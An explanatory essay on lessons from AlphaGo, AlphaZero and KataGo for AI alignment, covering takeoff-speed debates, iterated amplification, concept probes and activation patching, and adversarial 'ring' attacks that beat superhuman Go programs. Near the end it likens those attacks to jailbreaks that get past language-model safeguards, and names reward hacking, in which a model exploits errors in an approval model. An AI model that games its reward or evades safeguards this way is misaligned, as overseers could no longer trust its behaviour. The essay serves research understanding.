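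In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how big the jump was. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind had put computer Go about five or six years ahead of its previous trend, measuring progress in handicap stones. Yudkowsky suspected that someone could choose a measure like that in hindsight to make the jump look predictable. Christiano then recalculated in Elo points. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which meant 16 years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for better hardware and for the way self-play exaggerates rating differences, his best guess was about ten years ahead of trend. He still didn't expect AI as a whole to develop like this, because few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did, and he thought jumps became rarer as more money and effort went into a technology.

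The objection about practice data is stronger than Yudkowsky allowed. Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero unlimited games with perfectly reliable results. It also gave the program an opponent that was always about as good as itself, so the problems became harder only as the program improved. Plaat thinks this is why self-play was faster than learning from expert games, and adds that in most real problems nobody can sort the examples from easy to hard.

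Each game also took only about 84 seconds at the estimated pace. If the games had lasted two hours, as games between people can, the same 1,595 machines would have needed more than eight months. Outside games, the outcomes of many decisions take months or years, and a government can't run copies of its economy to compare policies. Yudkowsky's comparison with human players shows that computers can make much better use of easily generated experience than people can, but it doesn't show how much of the experience needed for other tasks can be generated easily.

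However, part of the assumption he wanted written down has failed. A language model can take in a large share of recorded human knowledge during months of pretraining, so AI systems evidently can absorb what people took centuries to learn. But they did it by reading what people had written, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without using human games.

Hanson's description fits AlphaZero well, since it needed a separate network for each game, but it fits language models badly. In 2017, a reader who found Hanson more convincing listed what would move them towards Yudkowsky's view, including long-run data showing AI systems gaining ability without becoming more complicated. Language models have come close to this, because one fairly simple design, trained on more text with more computation, learned to translate, write code and answer questions about medicine. Hanson's estimate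 of centuries now looks far too long. He has been more accurate about whether one team would leave everyone else behind, since several companies have stayed close together at the front.

### Christiano's use of the same program

Christiano was interested in what AlphaGo Zero's network learned to imitate. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) starts from the familiar problem that reinforcement learning optimizes a reward function, but nobody knows how to write one that faithfully captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's training loop suggested another approach.

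A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Christiano calls the search a policy-improvement operator, because it turns the network's policy into a better one for the network to learn from. If p_n is the network's policy after n rounds and S is the search, each round aims for

p_(n+1) ≈ S(p_n)

The process settles when p = S(p), meaning the network already predicts what the search would choose. The policy it settles on depends heavily on S. If someone found an operator that made a policy more capable without changing its goal, they could apply it repeatedly to get a system that was both powerful and aligned.

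Tree search wouldn't be that operator in the real world, because it steers towards whatever the value estimate scores highly. If the goal is slightly wrong, a stronger search optimizes for the wrong goal more effectively. Christiano suggested that thinking for longer might work instead. A system whose goal is already, at least roughly, to be aligned might become both smarter and better aligned if it had more time to consider each decision.

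### One round of iterated amplification

The method he developed from this is called iterated amplification. Suppose a person, H, has an AI assistant, A₀, which has learned to do H's office work about as well as H does. A client asks H to plan a conference. H asks one copy of A₀ to find suitable dates, another to compare venues and a third to draw up a budget. H notices that the cheapest venue is available only on a public holiday, sends one copy back to look for alternatives, and assembles the results into a plan. In this step, called amplification, H and the copies produce a better plan than H or A₀ could alone in the same time, and H understands each piece of it.

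In the next step, distillation, the developers collect many requests with the group's finished answers and train a new model, A₁, to produce such answers directly. A₁ does alone what previously took H and three copies of A₀. In the next round, H works with three copies of A₁.

If every step worked perfectly, A₁ would match a team of four people, A₂ a team of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, and A₃ a team of 40. After ten rounds the model would match a team of 88,573, although H never has to supervise more than three assistants. The goal is implicit in how H divides up the work and judges the results, and no formula defines a good plan at any point.

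Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried this on five toy problems. In one of them, a table maps each number from 1 to 64 to another, and the model has to predict where a given number ends up after as many as 64 steps. The model answers at random at first, but it learns single steps by copying the expert, who can look them up in the table. The expert can then find a two-step answer by asking the model for one step and then for one more. Once the model has learned two-step answers, two questions give four steps. If each round doubles the distance, seven rounds are enough to reach 64.

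The researchers compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. It solved all five problems, at worst somewhat more slowly, and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

These results show that the loop can be stable even when the model learns only from answers that earlier versions of it helped to produce. But they don't show that people can divide up real problems this way, because a hand-written algorithm took the place of H and every question had a correct answer that a computer could check. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

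### Does alignment survive the copying?

Amplification is fairly easy to inspect because H sees the smaller questions and their answers. Distillation replaces this process with a neural network that may reach the same answers by a different route. Christiano and colleagues expected this and considered it useful, since solving a problem piece by piece can be very inefficient. But it means H's careful supervision of the group doesn't carry over to the model. The model could match the group on every training question and still behave differently on new ones.

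In the discussion below Christiano's post, one commenter called making distillation safe the hardest part of the approach. Another participant suggested possible remedies, such as searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and inspecting its internal workings. The first commenter doubted that a model trained under these restrictions could keep up with competitors who ignored them. The commenter gave OpenAI a 5% chance of building an aligned general AI by this method in twice the time it would need if it didn't worry about safety, and a 30% chance in ten times the time. Christiano had been much more hopeful, writing in 2017 that the basic strategy had perhaps a 50% chance of eventually working for the most advanced RL agents, though neither estimate rests on much data.

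The comparison with Go has another weakness. People judge a Go program only by how often it wins, which hides the difference between capability and alignment. A program that searches very well but has a value network that rewards some irrelevant pattern of stones would be highly skilled at steering games towards that pattern, and would lose most of them. A beginner who tries to win is less capable but better aligned with the purpose of the game.

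AlphaGo Zero could have developed a similar fault. If its network overvalued a bad position, the search would steer towards it, but the resulting games would tend to end in losses, and training on those losses would lower the estimate. Errors introduced by distillation were therefore tolerable as long as later rounds removed them faster than they built up. An amplified assistant has no final score to correct it, only H's judgement and the work of earlier copies. Suppose, crudely, that each distillation preserves 99% of what H cares about and that nothing later restores the rest. After 70 rounds, only about half would remain. AlphaGo Zero shows that repeated amplification and distillation can produce enormous capability, but it doesn't show that the process would preserve a person's goals, because the rules of Go kept its own goal fixed throughout.

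### The argument about speed since 2017

By 2021, Yudkowsky was saying that capabilities had scaled a great deal without self-improvement. Simple designs became more general as developers added computation, and he thought this showed that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view had been. But it also made a sudden leap less necessary. If ordinary scaling could bring AI to about the human level, he reasoned, AI might stay at interesting levels short of superintelligence for a while before anything like foom began. Language models have spent years better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, while AlphaGo Zero went from random play to beating the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in a day and a half. The expectation of a fast ascent has held for a game with plentiful practice and a clear winner, but so far it has described broad ability poorly.

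Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that progress would speed up sharply once AI did much of the research itself, and whether it will remains an open question. In their 2021 discussion, Christiano agreed that the change would be extremely fast if AI became good at improving AI in the way AlphaZero became good at games, but he expected something more gradual. He argued that people can measure how well AI systems make further AI progress without human help, and he thought this ability would rise continuously, so a long period of useful but limited help would come before any explosion. Yudkowsky thought progress would speed up abruptly above some level of ability, as it had when humans emerged from earlier hominids.

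## What AlphaZero's chess network learned, and whether it can be steered

Computers had been beating the best human chess players for twenty years when AlphaZero appeared in December 2017, so its strength alone was not very surprising. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, mainly through brute force, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported that AlphaZero, given only the rules, overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, then won 28 games of a 100-game match against it and drew the other 72. Some chess programmers complained that the time limits had handicapped Stockfish. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a longer match, played under conditions closer to those of a computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6.

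AlphaZero's style attracted as much attention as its results. It would give up a pawn or a piece with no quick way of winning it back, and many moves later the opponent's pieces would be stuck. Conventional programs rarely played like this because their formulas weighted material, the total worth of a side's pieces, heavily. Hassabis called the play almost alien. The grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen said he now knew what it would look like if a superior species landed on Earth and played chess.

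As with AlphaGo Zero, the moves alone can't show whether the concepts behind them were alien too, so researchers looked inside the network.

### What a concept probe measures

AlphaZero's chess network converts a board position into move probabilities through 20 layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, with 16,384 in each layer. A concept probe is a simple formula for predicting a human concept from the activations of one layer. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) defined a concept as anything a short program can compute from a position. Some concepts are simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and others are more involved, such as how freely the pieces can move. They took some concepts from Stockfish's evaluation formula and wrote another 116 themselves.

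For a concept with a numerical value, the probe is

g(z) = w·z + b

where z is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight and b is a constant. The researchers fitted w and b on 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and left the network itself unchanged. They then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. The score, r², compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the concept's average value. If the guesser's squared errors average 4 and the probe's average 1, r² is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1.

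A probe's formula has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the concept directly from the positions of the pieces. McGrath and colleagues also ran their probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. If a probe does badly on both but well on the trained network, training must have made the concept easier to read.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

Many of the probes worked. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report in the study's preprint that probes of the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75, once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. Probes could also detect whether a player was in check, whether the opponent's queen could be captured, and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move.

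The network learned the concepts in an order familiar to chess teachers. It learned most of the importance of material first, between about 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. Mobility and king safety began to matter much more from around 32,000 steps, and the network's use of standard opening moves grew quickly between 25,000 and 60,000. When the researchers tried to predict the network's value estimate from piece counts alone, the weights moved towards those in beginners' books as training continued, with a queen worth nine pawns and a rook five.

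Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, assessed the same period from games between successive versions, before seeing the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version misjudged material in complicated positions, and it lost all 100 of its games against the 32,000-step version. The main weakness he saw in the 32,000-step version was king safety, and it won only one of its 100 games against the 64,000-step version.

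AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players, though. The earliest recorded human games nearly all begin by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players widened their choice over five centuries. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 first moves alike and then narrowed its choice. Its preferences also depended partly on chance. In one position from the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two replies that experts now consider about equally good. One training run gave the first reply a probability of 92.8%, and another gave it 5.5%. Some of AlphaZero's apparently distinctive opening preferences may therefore come from its random starting point.

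These results count against the simple form of the alien-concepts intuition, because AlphaZero learned entirely through self-play and still ended up with something close to many human concepts. This makes sense if those concepts help any player win at chess.

The probe results also leave a lot of room for unfamiliar concepts. A probe can only find a concept that someone chose to test, and most of these probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts mainly covered the earlier layers. When they broke the activations of later layers into recurring patterns without using human labels, they couldn't explain most of the patterns. Some human concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard or impossible to read at any layer, although the penalty on the probe's weights may be part of the reason.

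A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because the probe might be detecting something that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues found an example in the probe's worst errors on Stockfish's score. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe overrated White's position, White could take Black's queen, usually in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for the next capture, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for some of what comes next.

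### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts without naming them in advance. They used the fact that AlphaZero's search prefers some continuations to others. For each position they recorded the network's activations along the continuation it chose, z⁺, and along a worse one, z⁻. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

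v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t

and had as few large entries as possible. If v happened to track how much room White's pieces have, the inequality would mean that White has at least as much room at each step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected one. Reversing it finds plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

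This produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages.

The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts for teachability. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then filtered for novelty. They tried to rebuild each v from patterns of activation found in human games, and again from patterns found in AlphaZero's games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always did better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

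Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
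|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. Each player saw different concepts, and chance decided which puzzles came before and after the lesson, so the later ones may have been easier for some players. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, that the answer in this experiment was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players at this level, who look for unobvious moves all the time. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle the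 matter, but only the student networks had that comparison.

One puzzle illustrates the concepts. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's king slightly exposed because the pawn has advanced. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, losing nine points of material for six by the usual count, and continues developing pieces. White stands better with Black's pawn on h6 but would be lost without it there.

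Strong players already knew every idea in this plan, such as provoking a weakness and giving up material for a long-term advantage. The novelty was in combining them in a position where players following human principles would choose a different plan. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. They also argue that any description in words will make a new concept sound like old ones, because the words come from old ideas. That's reasonable, but it makes the claim of novelty hard to test.

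The study tested only concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, so it can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero's network represents. Many of the rejected candidates were probably noise, but some may have been real ideas that can't be learned from a handful of puzzles.

### Looking ahead without a search

AlphaZero looks ahead with a hand-written search, but the mate threats and queen captures in McGrath and colleagues' results suggest that its network also looks ahead a little on its own. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off the search and used only the network, which still plays at a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

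From 900,000 chess puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice, even though no piece moves there until two moves later (counting each player's turn as one move).

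To check, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards, then ran it on the original again while replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board, a technique called activation patching. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's next piece would land cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would take a move from 50% to about 13%. Among nearly all the other squares, the most influential one in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to about 37%.

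A probe could also read from the activations the move a player would make after its next one, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing one number out of about 1.5 million of the same type was enough to lower a correct move's probability from 50% to 18% or less. That number controls how much information flows from the later move's square to the immediate move's square.

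The puzzles were unusually tactical, and Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each. They didn't claim that Leela compares alternatives, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies a lot between positions. The network also may not play the move its look-ahead leads to. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network seems to find a correct solution but lose it before its final answer, and attributes this to learned habits overriding the look-ahead.

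This version of Leela learned by imitating the output of an earlier version's search, so it's perhaps unsurprising that some of the search ended up inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had no search to copy. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from reward alone, and nobody gave it a simulator of the game.

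Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets before the agent moved anything. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one puzzle, the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then shifted to a longer one that worked.

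The arrows could still have been a by-product of some other process, so the researchers edited the activations that represented the plan. The agent then formed and carried out the plan they had inserted. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the internal plan influences what the agent does. It also shows that training with reward can produce planning that no engineer programmed, at least in a small world where every action has a predictable result.

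### Reading, editing and instructing

In a December 2025 exchange about whether hard-to-steer AI systems would sell, one participant described systems like AlphaZero as near-total black boxes that are very hard to steer on purpose. "Near-total black boxes" is too strong for the networks in these studies. Researchers can read dozens of human concepts from AlphaZero, a future move from Leela and a whole route from the Sokoban agent. But much of what AlphaZero computes in its later layers, which are closest to its choice of move, is still unexplained.

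Whether the network can be steered depends on what counts as steering. Editing activations can change which move a network prefers. Jenner and colleagues' edits mostly made Leela worse at finding the right move, which helps to explain how Leela works but isn't much use for directing it. The Sokoban experiment went further, since the researchers chose the plan and the agent followed it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report a similar result for AlphaZero itself in the preprint of their study. When they strengthened the activations corresponding to a concept, the network's chosen moves shifted towards that concept.

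Such edits have practical limits. McGrath and colleagues warned in their preprint that altering activations directly could push a network into states it never encountered in training, where its later computations might stop making sense. Concepts also depend on one another. If a queen is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose its own king to check, an edit can't change the facts about the queen without changing facts about the king. And when AlphaZero plays with search, the effect of an edit that only makes a move look more likely may not last, because the search can outweigh a misleading prior, as AlphaGo's did with Move 37. An edit that distorted the value estimates would be more dangerous, since the search would then favor moves that led to wrongly overrated positions.

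None of these studies gave a network an instruction. AlphaZero's chess network takes in 119 eight-by-eight grids of numbers, which encode where the pieces are in the last eight positions, including the current one, whether positions have repeated, whose turn it is, who may still castle and how many moves have gone by. This input has no place for a request, such as to keep the queen or to play for a draw against a child. Language models, by contrast, take instructions as text.

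Programmers can also change AlphaZero's behaviour in cruder ways. Its search is ordinary code, so a programmer could delete every move that puts the queen at risk, or change the score that the search assigns to a draw. DeepMind also trained AlphaZero to play variants of chess that Kramnik proposed. But with these methods, someone has to turn each request into code or a new training run, which is easy for "keep your queen" and much harder for "play an instructive game".

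DeepMind chose to build AlphaZero without an input for requests, and reinforcement learning didn't require leaving it out. Someone could train a chess network with such an input, as long as the reward depended on whether the program complied. DeepMind had little reason to do this, because it only wanted AlphaZero to win.

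## How weak players beat superhuman Go programs (2022 onward)

By 2022, Go programs that used AlphaZero's method had been far stronger than any person for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed that such a program could still lose badly to a weak player. They chose KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an opponent that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo more than 97% of the time, even when KataGo searches enough to outplay any professional.

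### Training an opponent for one victim

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself. It learned only from its own side of each game, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not to resemble it. Its tree search used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its parameters. The adversary started with random parameters and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first played an early, much weaker version of KataGo and faced stronger versions as it improved.

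The researchers' first adversary won on something close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. This adversary left hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules KataGo used, the uncaptured stones stopped the territory from counting. The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

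They trained another adversary against the patched version, and this one found a flaw in how KataGo judges the board. It also worked against the unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps KataGo, but at 10 million simulations it needs over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary used 600 simulations per move and did no better with more, so it probably wasn't winning by looking further ahead. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

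The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, so they can't represent this cycle.

### The ring

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board.

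The adversary makes a group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills in its liberties. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, and a novice who knew about the trick could save them, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring and wins.

For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online guide to the exploit, describes KataGo's moves until then as small and rather slack, like the ones AlphaGo played when it estimated that it was far ahead. In 2016, people learned to interpret such moves as a sign that the program had the game under control, but in these games KataGo is wrong to rate itself far ahead.

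David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups shaped like a branching tree but fails when the stones form a loop. Such a method might keep a running count from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. The count would stop at the ends of a branching group, but in a ring it could keep going round and include the same liberties twice, making the group look safer than it is. Nobody has shown that KataGo does exactly this. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a ring and on a position where changing a single stone broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a small part of them differed sharply in layer 26.

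Millions of games of self-play didn't remove the flaw because both sides use the same network. Losses normally correct the network's estimate of a position it overvalues, but only if the opponent exploits the mistake. If the network rates the ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack it, so the losses that would correct the estimate rarely occur.

### A person using the method unaided

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the study, learned the trick from the adversary's games and then played it without computer help. According to *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, Pelrine beat a top KataGo bot on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a lead so large that a human professional would almost never lose with it. He beat Leela Zero in six of nine games when it ran 4,096 simulations per move, and he beat both programs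 when they ran 100,000.

The trained adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't been trained against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because its search kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made. Pelrine understood the strategy and could adapt it. Other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. One 5-kyu player, a fairly ordinary amateur, also reported a success.

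Wang and colleagues cite a similar result for AlphaZero. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the replica played without search, and in 65% when it used 800 simulations per move.

### Defences, and attacks on the defences

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, still using a ring attack.

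Wu had expected something like this. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he explained that the network had mostly improved at positions a few moves before the capture. An attacker who made the loss inevitable much earlier could probably still win, because improvement has to spread from later positions to earlier ones over many rounds of training.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was Wu's, which by then had run for much longer. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers then trained new attackers against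 each defence. The 27% in the table comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's wins, by the defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 56% at 65,536 |
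| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the arms race's last adversary | 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one in return. But Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, and the adversary has arranged the board so that this rule blocks the recapture. An adversary group that had looked dead then survives. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

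The transformer result counts against the idea that convolutional networks cause the blind spot. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself is the cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would avoid the problem. Their transformer was also weaker than KataGo. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 simulations per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

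The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table stopped improving at a 4% win rate against a defended KataGo using 4,096 simulations, while the original one had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo at that level. In the arms race, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them once they were known. But KataGo doesn't generalize well from one ring to another. A person would use the same defence whether the ring had a small group inside or a large one, but a network that has learned to handle one can still fail on the other.

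### Robustness at the end of 2026

A later result from Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), looks promising. Alternating convolutional and transformer layers cut the estimated chance of the ring attack succeeding to 24%, from about 70% with a purely convolutional network. But they measured this on 24 recorded games by the old adversary, and Wu's defence had also done well against that adversary. Both of their networks had also learned by imitating human games instead of through self-play.

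KataGo's own training run switched to transformers in August 2026, and its strongest network is now a transformer. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train a new attacker against these networks. Wu counts circular groups among the remaining weaknesses of Go programs, according to Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. It is safest to assume that a determined attacker could still find a circular-group attack that works, though probably with more effort than in 2022.

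### Can people spot a superhuman player's mistakes?

In 2016, Yudkowsky argued that anyone who thinks they see a mistake by a program like AlphaGo should assume the mistake is their own. This is still good advice in ordinary play. When Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in July 2026, he took a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* (Son, 2026) quotes him explaining that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin won the match 2–1, a better result than many experts had predicted (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026).

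Shin judged KataGo's second move of the first game to be about a one-point mistake, but the move made a month of his preparation useless, and he lost that game. A program that starts 18 points behind may well do better with a slightly bad move that its opponent hasn't studied, so even this example is not a clear exception to Yudkowsky's rule.

The ring is a clear exception to Yudkowsky's rule. An amateur who knows the trick and sees KataGo ignore a threatened ring can tell without a computer that KataGo is making a mistake that will lose the game. Someone who followed the rule would wrongly trust KataGo. Before the match, Shin said that people could lure programs into mistakes in AlphaGo's day but now have to meet them with skill (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, 2026). That fits normal Go, but Pelrine had given an earlier KataGo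 nine stones and won by luring it into a mistake.

Still, it took a program that searched for weaknesses over a very large number of games to find the ring. Professionals and amateurs had studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. Yudkowsky's comparison with share prices fits this case better than his rule does, because investors who spend heavily on research sometimes find patterns that nobody can see by looking at a chart.

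Yudkowsky called AlphaGo "superhuman with bugs" and expected unambiguously superhuman programs without the bugs to settle the question within a few years. The programs did become unambiguously superhuman, but they still had some of the bugs.

### Flawed optimizers and alignment

KataGo is unlike the flawless optimizer in the alignment thought experiments. The time machine that Yudkowsky used as a model of such an optimizer would have saved the ring of stones that KataGo lost. If a dangerous AI had similar weaknesses, people much less capable than the AI might be able to exploit them.

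I don't take much comfort from this. Wang and colleagues needed about 2,200 days of graphics-card time and an opponent that never learned from its defeats. Developers can arrange such conditions when testing a system, but people in a real conflict with an AI probably couldn't. Tseng and colleagues suggest that letting the program keep learning during an attack might protect it. A weakness also might not help the people who need one. KataGo's weakness makes it lose a board game, but a weakness in a system that runs something important could make it do harm.

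A system that is very strong on average can still be unreliable in unusual situations. Tseng and colleagues point out that reliability should have been easy to achieve in Go, because KataGo is far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the defenders knew which attack to expect. They argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in the open-ended world. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and if self-play is the cause, systems that learn from more varied data might not share this particular weakness.

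Training a language model against a fixed network that predicts human approval resembles training an adversary against a frozen KataGo. The language model can learn to exploit the network's errors, which is called reward hacking, much as the adversary exploits KataGo's. Users can also attack language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls training on known attacks "a standard but flawed defense" for current AI systems, and cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 such systems. It also reports that developers have made the safeguards much more laborious to get past, which is roughly what the defences achieved in Go.

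## Language models trained on human text: which intuitions weakened (2020–2024)

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained to predict text, with no opponent, game to win or tree search. This training was enough for it to translate, answer questions and write passable stories. Over the next few years, similar systems came closer to general ability than anything based on AlphaZero. People who worried about alignment had to decide how much of what they had inferred from Go still applied.

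### What a language model has learned before any reward

AlphaZero's network started with random parameters, but pretraining has already shaped a language model by the time its developer begins training it on reward. For each fragment of a word, the pretraining loss is

−log p

where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. If that probability was 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 1%, the loss is 4.6. Training therefore favours anything that helps the model predict what people write.

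Suppose a story says that a nurse has given a patient the wrong dose and is afraid of losing her job. A language model can predict the next paragraph much better if it represents what nurses do, what fear leads people to do and what others think of a cover-up than if it has learned only grammar. It can learn about honesty from the many examples of honesty and dishonesty in human writing, without anyone having to define the concept.

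Unlike AlphaZero, a pretrained language model can take requests in words, but it doesn't reliably follow them. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as if completing an exam paper.

Pretraining has a single objective, predicting the next piece of text, which doesn't favour any outcome in the world. The same network will continue a speech for or against a tax.

### Why Leike became more optimistic

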